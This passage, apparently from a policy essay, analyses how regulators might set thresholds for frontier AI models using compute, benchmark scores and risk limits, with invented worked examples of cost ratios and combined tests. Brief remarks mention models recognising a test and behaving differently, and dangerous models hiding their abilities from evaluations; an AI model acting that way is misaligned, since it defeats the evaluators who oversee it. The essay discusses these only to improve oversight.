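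The claim looks doubtful for the lightest workloads. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter to write each token (a word or part of a word). In the smallest version of the Brexit campaign, a model with two billion parameters writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each. This takes about 10^16 operations, at least 100 times Puri's figure for the call centre. The comparison is safer for the recommendation engine, because the largest version of the Brexit campaign needs only about 6 × 10^17 operations.

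The policy conclusion still holds after this correction. A limit on computing low enough to stop the Brexit campaign would also stop some common and harmless work, beginning with whatever uses the most computing. For this kind of harm, more computing goes with less danger over part of the range, so no cut-off based on computing will work, and regulators need to measure something else. Puri suggests testing directly for abilities such as persuasion and deception.

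The study does not show that training thresholds fail at their main purpose. It concerns fraud, disinformation and abusive images, while the European and American thresholds are mainly about large-scale harm from the most capable models. Even if a campaign of 65,000 posts needs little computing, designing a biological weapon may need much more. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out the simulated campaigns well enough, and that developers may have tuned some of the models to do well on the benchmarks.

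### What benchmark scores get wrong

Puri's last caveat applies to any threshold on a benchmark score. The score can be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data (contamination) or because the developer tuned the model narrowly to that kind of question. It can be too low because evaluators did not bring out everything the model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to fine-tune models and apply other enhancements before judging their capabilities. If such enhancements improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, a test without them can seriously understate what a determined user would get from the model.

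One test can produce both errors. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a cut-off of 60. One model can solve half of all new questions of this type but has memorised the answers to 30 of these. It gets those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it scores 65 and the rule flags it. Another model could solve 70 of the questions with suitable tools and several attempts, but the evaluators ask each question once. It scores 55, and the rule passes it. The test ranks the two models in the wrong order, so no cut-off would flag the second and pass the first.

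More questions of the same kind would not correct these errors, because they are systematic. Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of equal difficulty and seeing whether the score drops. They can check for weak elicitation, the failure to bring out a model's full ability, by giving a second team more time and better tools and seeing whether the score rises. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. This is harder to check, since a second test that looks like the first may produce the same behaviour. Evaluators can make the test more like ordinary use, but they can't be sure they have succeeded.

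Saturation is a different fault, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists alongside contamination as a known problem. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. The scores may be accurate, but they no longer separate the most capable models from the rest, so the regulator needs a harder test.

There is no agreed list of tests that avoid these problems. European law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that researchers need a formal process for agreeing on what the state of the art is. Even a sound test measures only what its designers thought to include. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute as the main trigger because evaluations of dangerous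 capabilities cannot cover unknown ways of failing. It would still use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time.

### The dispute over compute

Bommasani finds three positions in the research literature. Some researchers support compute thresholds if regulators use them well, some reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and some would accept them only if combined with closer proxies.

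Heim and Koessler support using compute as a first filter. They say that direct estimates of risk and tests of capability are better measures of danger, but argue that a first filter has to work early and cheaply for every developer, which those measures cannot yet do. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score, because with a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. They concede that some high-compute models are of little concern, that some low-compute models may be dangerous, and that the proxy will get worse if capability stops growing predictably with compute. They expect any such change to be gradual.

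Hooker calls compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points to small models that outperform large ones, but mainly argues that researchers can't reliably predict which practical abilities will appear at which scale. They can forecast fairly well how training compute affects a model's success at predicting text, but they often base forecasts on fewer than 100 models. Hooker also argues that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. Hooker concedes that an operation count is the same on any hardware and that cloud providers could potentially verify it. Larger models also produce more toxic text and leak more private data, although these effects appear at sizes far below the legal thresholds.

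Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take the middle position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluding that thresholds based on compute "should not be used alone". Their reasons include the large differences between kinds of model, the shift of computing from training to answering, and that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They would prefer thresholds based on tests of risk or on a model's observed effects. But they admit that it is unclear which tests deserve trust, and that developers often don't know how people are using their models, especially when anyone can download them. They think compute, if governments use it at all, may work best as an initial filter, which Heim and Koessler also recommend.

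Heim and Koessler want closer tests to determine which safety measures a model needs, and Hooker wants compute to be at most one part of an index. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. This leaves a narrower practical disagreement about whether compute is good enough to decide which models get the closer tests. The answer depends mostly on compute's sensitivity, which nobody has measured.

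I think the answer also depends on which danger the regulator is looking for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, even though smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. If no model can yet help someone make a biological weapon, the first that can will probably be very large, so a compute threshold has a good chance of catching it. Once a model has that ability, distillation and better training methods can give it to smaller models, which the same threshold will start to miss. Hooker's evidence mostly concerns this later stage, while Heim and Koessler's case is strongest for the earlier one.

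## Pricing the two errors and deriving the cut-off

In the invented population, the three compute lines produce 12 misses and 29 false alarms, six misses and 98 false alarms, or three misses and 294 false alarms. To choose between them, a regulator has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. This number is the cost ratio r, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm.

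### The rule that minimises expected harm

Let a false alarm cause one unit of loss, so a miss causes r units, and let p be the probability that a model with a given compute figure is dangerous.

1. If the regulator flags the model, it is a false alarm with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is 1 − p.
2. If the regulator leaves the model alone, it is a miss with probability p. The expected cost is p × r.
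3. Flagging is cheaper when p × r is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as p being greater than 1/(1 + r).

At r = 50, the regulator should flag any model with more than a 1 in 51 chance (just under 2 percent) of being dangerous. Flagging models near this cut-off is correct even though most of them are harmless.

The rule can also be written in terms of the likelihood ratio. Step 3 is equivalent to requiring that the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), exceed 1/r. Those odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the starting odds, base rate/(1 − base rate), so the regulator should flag a model when its likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − base rate)/(base rate × r). With a base rate of 2 percent, this threshold is 49/r. Hardt and Recht derive a more general version, in which correct decisions can also carry costs, and prove that no other rule based on the same measurement has a lower expected cost.

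Applied to each band of compute, the rule gives the value of r above which the band is worth flagging.

| Band of compute | Dangerous | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | Flag if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher line | 8 | 29 | 13.3 | 3.7 |
| Higher line to signal A | 6 | 69 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Signal A to lower line | 3 | 196 | 0.75 | 65 |
| Below the lower line | 3 | 686 | 0.21 | 229 |

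Signal A is therefore the best of the three lines when r is between about 11 and 65. Adding up the costs at r = 50 confirms this:

- Higher line: 12 × 50 + 29 = 629 units
- Signal A: 6 × 50 + 98 = 398 units
- Lower line: 3 × 50 + 294 = 444 units

Without any measurement, the regulator could only flag every model, at a cost of 980 units, or flag none, at a cost of 1,000. Signal A is a poor detector, but using it cuts the cost by about 60 percent.

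The rule applies only to the models between the two lines, because the regulator would flag those above the higher line anyway. If r is 10, the cut-off probability is 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Only 8 percent of the models between the lines are dangerous, so flagging them adds more loss than it prevents. Applying the rule to all the models that signal A flags would wrongly favour signal A, because 12.5 percent of that larger group are dangerous. At this value of r, the loss is 149 units with the higher line and 158 with signal A.

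### Where the cost ratio comes from

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The ratio B/H corresponds to r.

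The cut-off therefore depends on the treatment as well as the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

For an AI model, the equivalent of the treatment is the duty that a flag triggers. Suppose a dangerous model that nobody flags causes $100 million of harm on average. The figures below are invented, but they show how three duties lead to different cut-offs on the same compute scale.

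| Duty after a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented per dangerous model | r | Best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and report | $50,000 | $5 million | 100 | Lower |
| Evaluate and reduce risks | $1 million | $50 million | 50 | Signal A |
| Stay off the market | $20 million | $100 million | 5 | Higher |

The cost of a miss here is only the part of the model's harm that the duty would have prevented. (Strictly, one should also subtract what the duty costs the developer of the dangerous model, but this lowers each r by one and changes none of the choices.) A light duty justifies a low cut-off only if it prevents enough harm. If publishing and reporting prevented $1 million of harm instead of $5 million, r would be 20, and the regulator should go back to signal A.

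Real laws don't follow this pattern. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the European Union set a lower compute threshold than President Biden's executive order, but attached more extensive duties to it. Both choices could still be right if European lawmakers thought a miss would be much more harmful, or expected their duties to prevent much more harm. But the right threshold depends on the duties attached to it, so a lawmaker who copies another country's number without its duties may set the wrong one.

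The cost of a false alarm is harder to estimate for heavy duties than for light ones. An unnecessary evaluation has a known price, but keeping a harmless model off the market also deprives its users of its benefits. Maritime regulators have estimated the benefits of an activity from company revenues. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that this would work badly for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

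Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which can happen when the definition of a disease includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. The same mistake can occur with AI, depending on how "dangerous" is defined. If a dangerous model is one that could help somebody build a weapon, the harm from a miss must be multiplied by the chance that somebody does. If it is one that will lead to an attack, the base rate already includes that chance. A regulator who used the second definition and then multiplied the harm by a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack would set r a thousand times too low.

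### Estimating a rare and very large harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt to quantify the harm from misuse. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the chance that one succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does. It calculates this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. It then scales the result by how freely people can access the model.

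For cybercrime, they start from an estimate that attacks cost the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. About 73 percent of this increase comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI, but the calculation does not account for their defences. Without those crimes, the increase is still about $18 billion a year.

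These totals are much less certain than they look. The $500 billion figure has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm scales with it. The researchers assumed the other inputs, including the number of extra attacks and the effect of restricting access. They claim strongly only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm if the true figure is anywhere in that interval.

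That is not precise enough to choose a line. If the central estimate of r were 50, the same interval would run from 10 to 100. The higher line is best if r is 10, signal A if r is 50, and the lower line if r is 100.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues give no figure for expected harm because they find the evidence too limited. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI helps with the early, informational stages. They have no agreed way to test its effect on some of the later ones, where practical skill and physical obstacles matter more.

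Rare catastrophes pose a further problem even when researchers have data. A distribution of harm has a fat tail if a few enormous events account for much of the total. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that harm exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible harm. A smaller exponent a means a fatter tail. The average harm is m × a/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1.

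Suppose that the smallest harm from a miss equals five false alarms.

| Exponent a | Median harm of a miss | Average harm of a miss (r) | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 | 15 | Signal A |
| 1.1 | 9 | 55 | Signal A |
| 1.02 | 10 | 255 | Flag every model |

The median loss from a miss is almost the same in all three cases, but the average rises 17-fold. A regulator who judged misses by the median loss would wrongly choose the higher cut-off in all three cases. Past incidents are of limited help, since it would take many hundreds to distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from one of 1.02.

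If the exponent is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and under the formula the regulator would flag every model, however weak the evidence. Real harm has a ceiling, if only because the world has a finite number of people, but r then depends on how much harm the regulator assumes the worst case would cause. With an exponent of 0.5, a ceiling 100 times higher makes the average about ten times higher.

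A very high r is a reason to flag more models, but not necessarily to put heavy duties on all of them. Heavy duties can prevent rare but very large benefits, such as a medical breakthrough, so the loss from a false alarm may have a fat tail too. Much less is lost if a flagged model only has to undergo a brief evaluation.

Some regulators deliberately give large accidents more than proportional weight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a Dutch nuclear limit that allows an accident with 10 deaths a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, but one with 100 deaths only 1 in 10 million. An accident ten times as large must be 100 times as rare, so each death in it counts ten times as much. Weighting AI harms by the square of their size would make the tail matter even more, because the average squared harm is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less, which includes every row of the table.

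### Capping one error instead

A regulator who does not want to price harm can set a limit on one error rate and minimize the other. This approach goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Their lemma caps false alarms, but a regulator who fears misses more can use the version described in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020), which picks the rule with the fewest false alarms among those whose miss rate is below a chosen limit.

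Among the three compute lines, a 30 percent limit on the miss rate leads to signal A, and a 20 percent limit leads to the lower line.

*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends the approach for problems such as disease screening, where a wrong result can cause anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify. The approach also helps with AI because the regulator doesn't need to know the base rate. However, measuring how often the rule misses dangerous systems requires a representative sample of them.

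With a small sample, the regulator can't be sure of meeting the limit. Suppose that signal A missed six of 20 dangerous models drawn at random from a much larger group. The observed miss rate is exactly 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 12 to 54 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 30 percent, the regulator would need to see two or fewer misses in the 20.

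A cap also implies a price, even if nobody states it. Hardt and Recht use this fact to prove the Neyman-Pearson lemma:

1. Take the likelihood-ratio cut-off that exactly meets the cap on false alarms.
2. Find the cost ratio that would make this cut-off the cheapest. In the invented population, it is 49 divided by the likelihood ratio at the cut-off.
3. Suppose that another rule also met the cap but caught more dangerous systems. It would have fewer misses and no more false alarms, so it would cost less.
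4. This contradicts step 2, so no such rule exists.

The same reasoning works for a cap on misses. If models exactly at signal A's line have a likelihood ratio of 2, a regulator who sets this line by capping misses is acting as if r were 24.5. The bands alone are enough to show that r must be between 11 and 65. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this connection to solve problems with capped errors as problems with weighted errors.

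The r implied by a cap on misses depends on how many models are dangerous, so it can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose that only two models in 1,000 were dangerous instead of 20, while signal A's error rates stayed the same. Under a 30 percent cap on misses, the regulator would still choose signal A, but the implied r would now be between about 116 and 665. The regulator would be accepting about ten times as many false alarms to prevent each miss. Anyone who prefers a cap should therefore work out the implied r and check whether they would defend it.

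### Limits on risk itself

A limit on the miss rate doesn't account for how much harm the missed systems do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the case for limiting the harm directly. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, unlike a compute threshold or a capability threshold (one based on what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack). For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

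Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries require operators to keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until the cost of further reduction is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a principle known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

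A regulator can translate a risk threshold into a cut-off on a proxy. Suppose the regulator accepts no more than $1 million of expected harm from any unflagged model, and a dangerous model causes $100 million of harm. The regulator must then flag every model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. This is the same as setting r at 99, which gives the lower line.

Risk thresholds let regulators measure different dangers in the same unit, so that they don't unknowingly tolerate far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. They also commit a company to a limit before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Their main weakness is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company with a limit to meet has a reason to produce low estimates. The 2024 paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds,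 and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

Later work has mostly accepted this division of labour but has made slow progress on the numbers. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea to harms such as discrimination and recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. They caution that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events, to make cyber thresholds more quantitative, but it finds no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

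Companies have done less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that companies mostly use capability thresholds and often leave out the safety margins that the European code of practice requires. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (help in making a weapon) identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

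The choice of baseline can also weaken a risk threshold. Ziosi and colleagues write that many companies measure only the risk a new model adds relative to a competitor's model or their own previous one. Each increase can then look small while the total risk keeps rising. Even with a fixed limit per model, the total can grow with the number of models. In the invented population, a model that signal A does not flag has only a 0.7 percent chance of being dangerous, but six of the 888 unflagged models are dangerous.

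Even Anterola and colleagues, who estimate risk in dollars, say their lowest proposed cyber threshold would stand if their dollar figures changed. It is a capability threshold, which a model crosses if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once. If developers shared this threshold, it would cover two models from April 2026 that their frameworks treated differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI's framework triggered extra safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold.

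### Objections to pricing

Many people object that deaths, lost rights and compliance costs have no common measure. Ziosi and colleagues lend this objection some support, since they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty and note that it works badly for harms nobody can quantify. Measuring each harm in its own unit helps in part. Anterola and colleagues count biological harm in casualties to avoid a disputed conversion into dollars. But a regulator who wants to weigh those casualties against the cost of evaluations still has to make the conversion.

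Lawmakers already make rough comparisons of this kind. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the two limits are meant to be equally serious, they imply about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. Even someone who rejects that figure as the value of a life accepts some number of false alarms per miss when they set a cut-off, and it is better to know that number. The regulator often doesn't need an exact value of r, since signal A is the best of the three lines for any r between 11 and 65.

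A more troubling objection is that adding up the harms from the two errors hides the fact that they fall on different people. In the medical model, the same patient gets both the benefits and the side effects. With AI, false alarms harm developers and their customers, while the victims of a miss may never have used the model and may live in another country.

The choice of cut-off also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose society's r is 50, but a developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm and only a tenth of the loss from a miss. The developer's own r is then 5, so the developer will prefer the higher cut-off, which gives society a loss of 629 units instead of 398. This is a strong argument for letting a public body set r. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that engineers and companies cannot legitimately set acceptable failure rates for themselves, and finds that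 no major jurisdiction has yet set them. A public body can also change who pays, for instance by funding evaluations, or give more weight to harm that falls on people who have no say. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

Others argue that some risks should be subject to an absolute limit, whatever must be given up to meet it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces this idea to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. In practice, a company under commercial pressure would find an absolute limit harder to dispute than a value assigned to a harm.

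But a regulator that adopts a prohibition must still decide how much evidence should trigger it. To ensure that no dangerous model ever escaped scrutiny, the regulator would have to flag all 1,000 models, which almost nobody would accept if a flag kept a model off the market. Even aviation accepts some risk, with a limit of one in a billion.

The two approaches can work together, as they do in the nuclear industry. A regulator can forbid the release of any model known to exceed a certain risk, without weighing the benefits in each case, and still use r to decide which models to investigate. Choosing that level of risk requires a judgment about costs and benefits, and regulators have chosen very different levels. According to a survey cited in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100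 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

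## Requiring either of two criteria, or both

Moving the compute line can't reduce both errors at once, so suppose the regulator adds a capability test with its own cut-off. A score above that cut-off is signal B. Signal B flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 147 of the 980 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its false-alarm rate is 0.15. Used on its own at r = 50, it gives a loss of 4 × 50 + 147 = 347 units, compared with 398 for signal A.

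A regulator that uses both signals must decide what to do when they disagree. It can flag a model if at least one signal is positive (the either-rule) or only if both are (the both-rule). *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2024) lists several other names common in medicine. The either-rule is also called "believe the positive", the "disjunctive positivity criterion" or OR, and the both-rule is called "believe the negative", the "conjunctive positivity criterion" or AND.

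### How the two rules change the errors

We assume for now that the signals err independently. Signal B is then equally likely to miss a dangerous model whether or not signal A misses it, and equally likely to flag a harmless model whether or not signal A flags it. We write s for a signal's sensitivity and f for its false-alarm rate.

1. The either-rule misses a dangerous model only if both signals miss it, which has probability (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B) = 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Its sensitivity is 0.94.
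2. The either-rule leaves a harmless model alone only if both signals do, which has probability (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B) = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Its false-alarm rate is 0.235.
3. The both-rule catches a dangerous model only if both signals catch it. Its sensitivity is s_A × s_B = 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.
4. The both-rule flags a harmless model only if both signals flag it. Its false-alarm rate is f_A × f_B = 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015.

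The results for the invented population are averages, so they include fractions of a model.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Correct flags | Cost at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A alone | 6 | 98 | 14 of 112 | 398 |
| Signal B alone | 4 | 147 | 16 of 163 | 347 |
| Either-rule | 1.2 | 230 | 19 of 249 | 290 |
| Both-rule | 8.8 | 15 | 11 of 26 | 455 |

Neither rule reduces both misses and false alarms compared with signal A. The either-rule removes most of the misses but more than doubles the false alarms. The both-rule misses 44 percent of the dangerous models, though it removes most of the false alarms. Böttcher and colleagues show that this pattern holds for any number of tests. The tests don't have to be independent, because a second ground for flagging can only add flags and a second condition can only remove them.

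The second signal is still worth having, because using it gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than moving the compute line. Lowering the line gave three misses and 294 false alarms, and the either-rule gives fewer of each. Raising the line gave 12 misses and 29 false alarms, and the both-rule gives fewer of each. The regulator still has to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

The exception is a signal that never gives false alarms, since including it in an either-rule adds none. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* (Marchiol, Caicedo Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on four rapid blood tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, in 771 pregnant women in Colombia, 79 of whom were infected. The STAT PAK test missed two infected women and flagged three uninfected ones. The BIOLINE test missed eight but flagged no uninfected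 women. An either-rule using the two tests would have missed one infected woman and raised the same three false alarms. Compute thresholds and benchmarks are both likely to flag some harmless systems.

### Which disagreements deserve a flag

Two signals can give four combined results. If the signals err independently, the likelihood ratio of a combined result is the product of the ratios for its two readings. A positive reading from signal A multiplies the odds of danger by 7, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.33. For signal B, the multipliers are 5.3 and 0.24. As before, a combined result justifies a flag when r exceeds 49 divided by its likelihood ratio.

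| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Likelihood ratio | Flag if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 11.2 | 14.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 |
| Only B positive | 4.8 | 132.3 | 1.78 | 27.6 |
| Only A positive | 2.8 | 83.3 | 1.65 | 29.8 |
| Neither positive | 1.2 | 749.7 | 0.08 | 625 |

As the cost ratio r rises, the regulator should flag one more row of this table at each step, which gives the lowest-cost rule for every value of r.

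| Cost ratio r | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Below 1.3 | Flag no model |
| 1.3 to 27.6 | Both-rule |
| 27.6 to 29.8 | Signal B alone |
| 29.8 to 625 | Either-rule |
| Above 625 | Flag every model |

The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the 223 models that only one signal flags. The conflicting results nearly cancel out, so about 3.4 percent of these models are dangerous, compared with 2 percent of all models. Flagging them makes sense only if a miss is at least about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Using signal A alone is never the best rule, because it flags the models that only A picks out but not those that only B picks out, which are slightly more likely to be dangerous.

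A law can combine the same two signals differently for different duties. In the earlier example of three duties, r was 50 for the duty to evaluate a model and reduce its risks, and 5 for keeping it off the market. The first duty would then apply if either signal were positive, and the ban only if both were.

A regulator can choose which of the four results to flag in 16 ways, but only the five rules in the table can ever have the lowest expected loss. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar prove the general version in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (2007). With n yes-or-no tests, there are 2^n possible results. A regulator can rank these by likelihood ratio and flag all those above a chosen cutoff. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other way of combining the tests catches more dangerous systems at the same false-alarm rate. For five tests, this reduces more than four billion possible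 rules to 33. Barreno and colleagues also prove that the either-rule and the both-rule are always among the remaining rules when the tests are informative and err independently.

A regulator with a fixed cap on false alarms may find that none of these rules exactly meets it. Even with a cap of 98 false alarms, which signal A meets exactly, the best rule on paper is to flag every model with two positive signals and a random 63 percent of those that only B flags. This catches 14.2 dangerous models on average, against 14 for signal A. That small gain would hardly justify a lottery that could treat two developers with identical results differently.

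### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies the same problem in organisations that must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad, using two evaluators who each make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, much as an inventor turned down by one firm can try another. If an evaluator approves a good project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The same formulas apply to bad projects, with a lower p. Polyarchies therefore accept more bad projects, and hierarchies reject more good ones.

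The model is about accepting projects, so applying it to flagging danger requires reversing its labels. If the project is the release of an AI model, an evaluator approves it by not raising a flag.

| Accepting projects | Flagging danger |
|---|---|
| Accepting a bad project | Miss |
| Rejecting a good project | False alarm |
| Hierarchy: both evaluators must approve | Either-rule: one flag stops the release |
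| Polyarchy: one approval is enough | Both-rule: only two flags stop the release |

The hierarchy corresponds to the either-rule, though it is easy to confuse with the both-rule because each requires two people to agree. A company whose safety team and security team must both approve a release is using the either-rule, since either team can block it.

In Sah and Stiglitz's comparison, both forms accept a project with two approvals and reject one with none, so they differ only over projects with one approval. The polyarchy, which accepts those projects, does better if they are worth accepting on average, and the hierarchy, which rejects them, does better if they are not. This is another form of the likelihood-ratio rule, and it also applies to AI models, for example when there are two independent signals, each as accurate as signal A.

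1. A dangerous model gets a split result with probability 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.42, which makes 8.4 dangerous models.
2. A harmless model gets one with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, which makes 176.4 harmless models.
3. Stopping all of them prevents 8.4 × r units of loss and causes 176.4. The either-rule is better if r exceeds 21.

Which rule is better depends on the errors of the individual tests as well as the cost ratio. At r = 49, releasing every model in the invented population would do as much harm as flagging every model. At that ratio, the either-rule is better for two tests like signal A, which miss 30 percent of dangerous models and flag 10 percent of harmless ones. If those percentages were swapped, the both-rule would be better. In *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* (2018), Wang, Huang and Luedtke likewise consider the both-rule useful for tests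 that rarely miss a disease but often flag healthy people.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judge that the conditions favouring polyarchies are the more plausible ones. That conclusion does not carry over to AI as support for the both-rule, because it rests partly on the premise that unprofitable ideas outnumber profitable ones. In the invented population, harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, and a miss may be far worse than a false alarm. A regulator has to work out the split decisions using figures for AI.

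### Requiring k signals out of n

With three or more signals, the regulator can also require more than one but not all of them to be positive. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse this kind of rule for a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k approve. If each of n independent signals is positive with probability p, the probability of at least k positives is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j signals from n. The either-rule extends to n signals as k = 1, and the both-rule as k = n.

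For three independent signals, each as accurate as signal A, the formula gives these results.

| Positive signals required | Misses | False alarms | Cheapest if r is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.5 | 266 | 63 to 1,323 |
| 2 of 3 | 4.3 | 27 | 3 to 63 |
| 3 of 3 | 13.1 | 1 | 0.14 to 3 |

Requiring two of three signals misses fewer dangerous models and flags fewer harmless ones than signal A alone. The either-rule and the both-rule can each reduce at most one of these errors. The two-of-three rule still classifies a model correctly when only one signal is wrong. At r = 50 its loss is 243 units, lower than that of any rule so far.

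Sah and Stiglitz prove that the payoff has a single peak as k changes, so a regulator can start at any k and change it by one at a time until the payoff stops rising. The best k for flagging danger falls as r or the base rate rises, because both make misses a greater concern. When the regulator adds signals, the best k rises, but by less than the number added. These results assume all signals are equally accurate. If one is much better than the others, counting positives gives it too little weight.

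In medical screening, accepting any one positive test can give very different error rates from requiring all tests to be positive. *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults* (2016) examined combinations of four short tests. Counting a person as positive if any of the four was positive gave a sensitivity of 99.55 percent, but the lowest specificity of any combination using that rule. Requiring all four to be positive gave a specificity of 94.07 percent, but low sensitivity.

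Rules can also contain other rules. For example, a rule could arrange four independent signals like A in two pairs and flag a model if both signals in at least one pair are positive. This rule misses 5.2 dangerous models and flags 20 harmless ones, again better than signal A on both errors. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation with enough layers of this kind makes perfect decisions if each member does better than chance. In their model, only the cost of so many evaluations prevents this. But the result also depends on independent errors. If two of the 20 dangerous models can hide their abilities from every test, more tests of the same kind will not find them.

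### Using more than a yes or a no

Signal A does not distinguish a model just above its threshold from one ten times larger. Using the compute bands from the earlier table keeps some of this information about size. If signal B's errors are independent of compute, an assessor can multiply each band's likelihood ratio by 5.3 when signal B is positive and by 0.24 when it is negative.

| Band of compute | Likelihood ratio if B is positive | Likelihood ratio if B is negative |
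|---|---|---|
| Above the higher line | 71 | 3.1 |
| Higher line to signal A | 23 | 1.0 |
| Signal A to lower line | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Below the lower line | 1.1 | 0.05 |

At r = 30, the regulator should flag every result with a ratio above 49/30, or about 1.6. It should therefore flag all models above the higher line, and those between the two lines if signal B is also positive. This rule misses 4.8 dangerous models and flags 69 harmless ones, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than signal A, using only two measurements.

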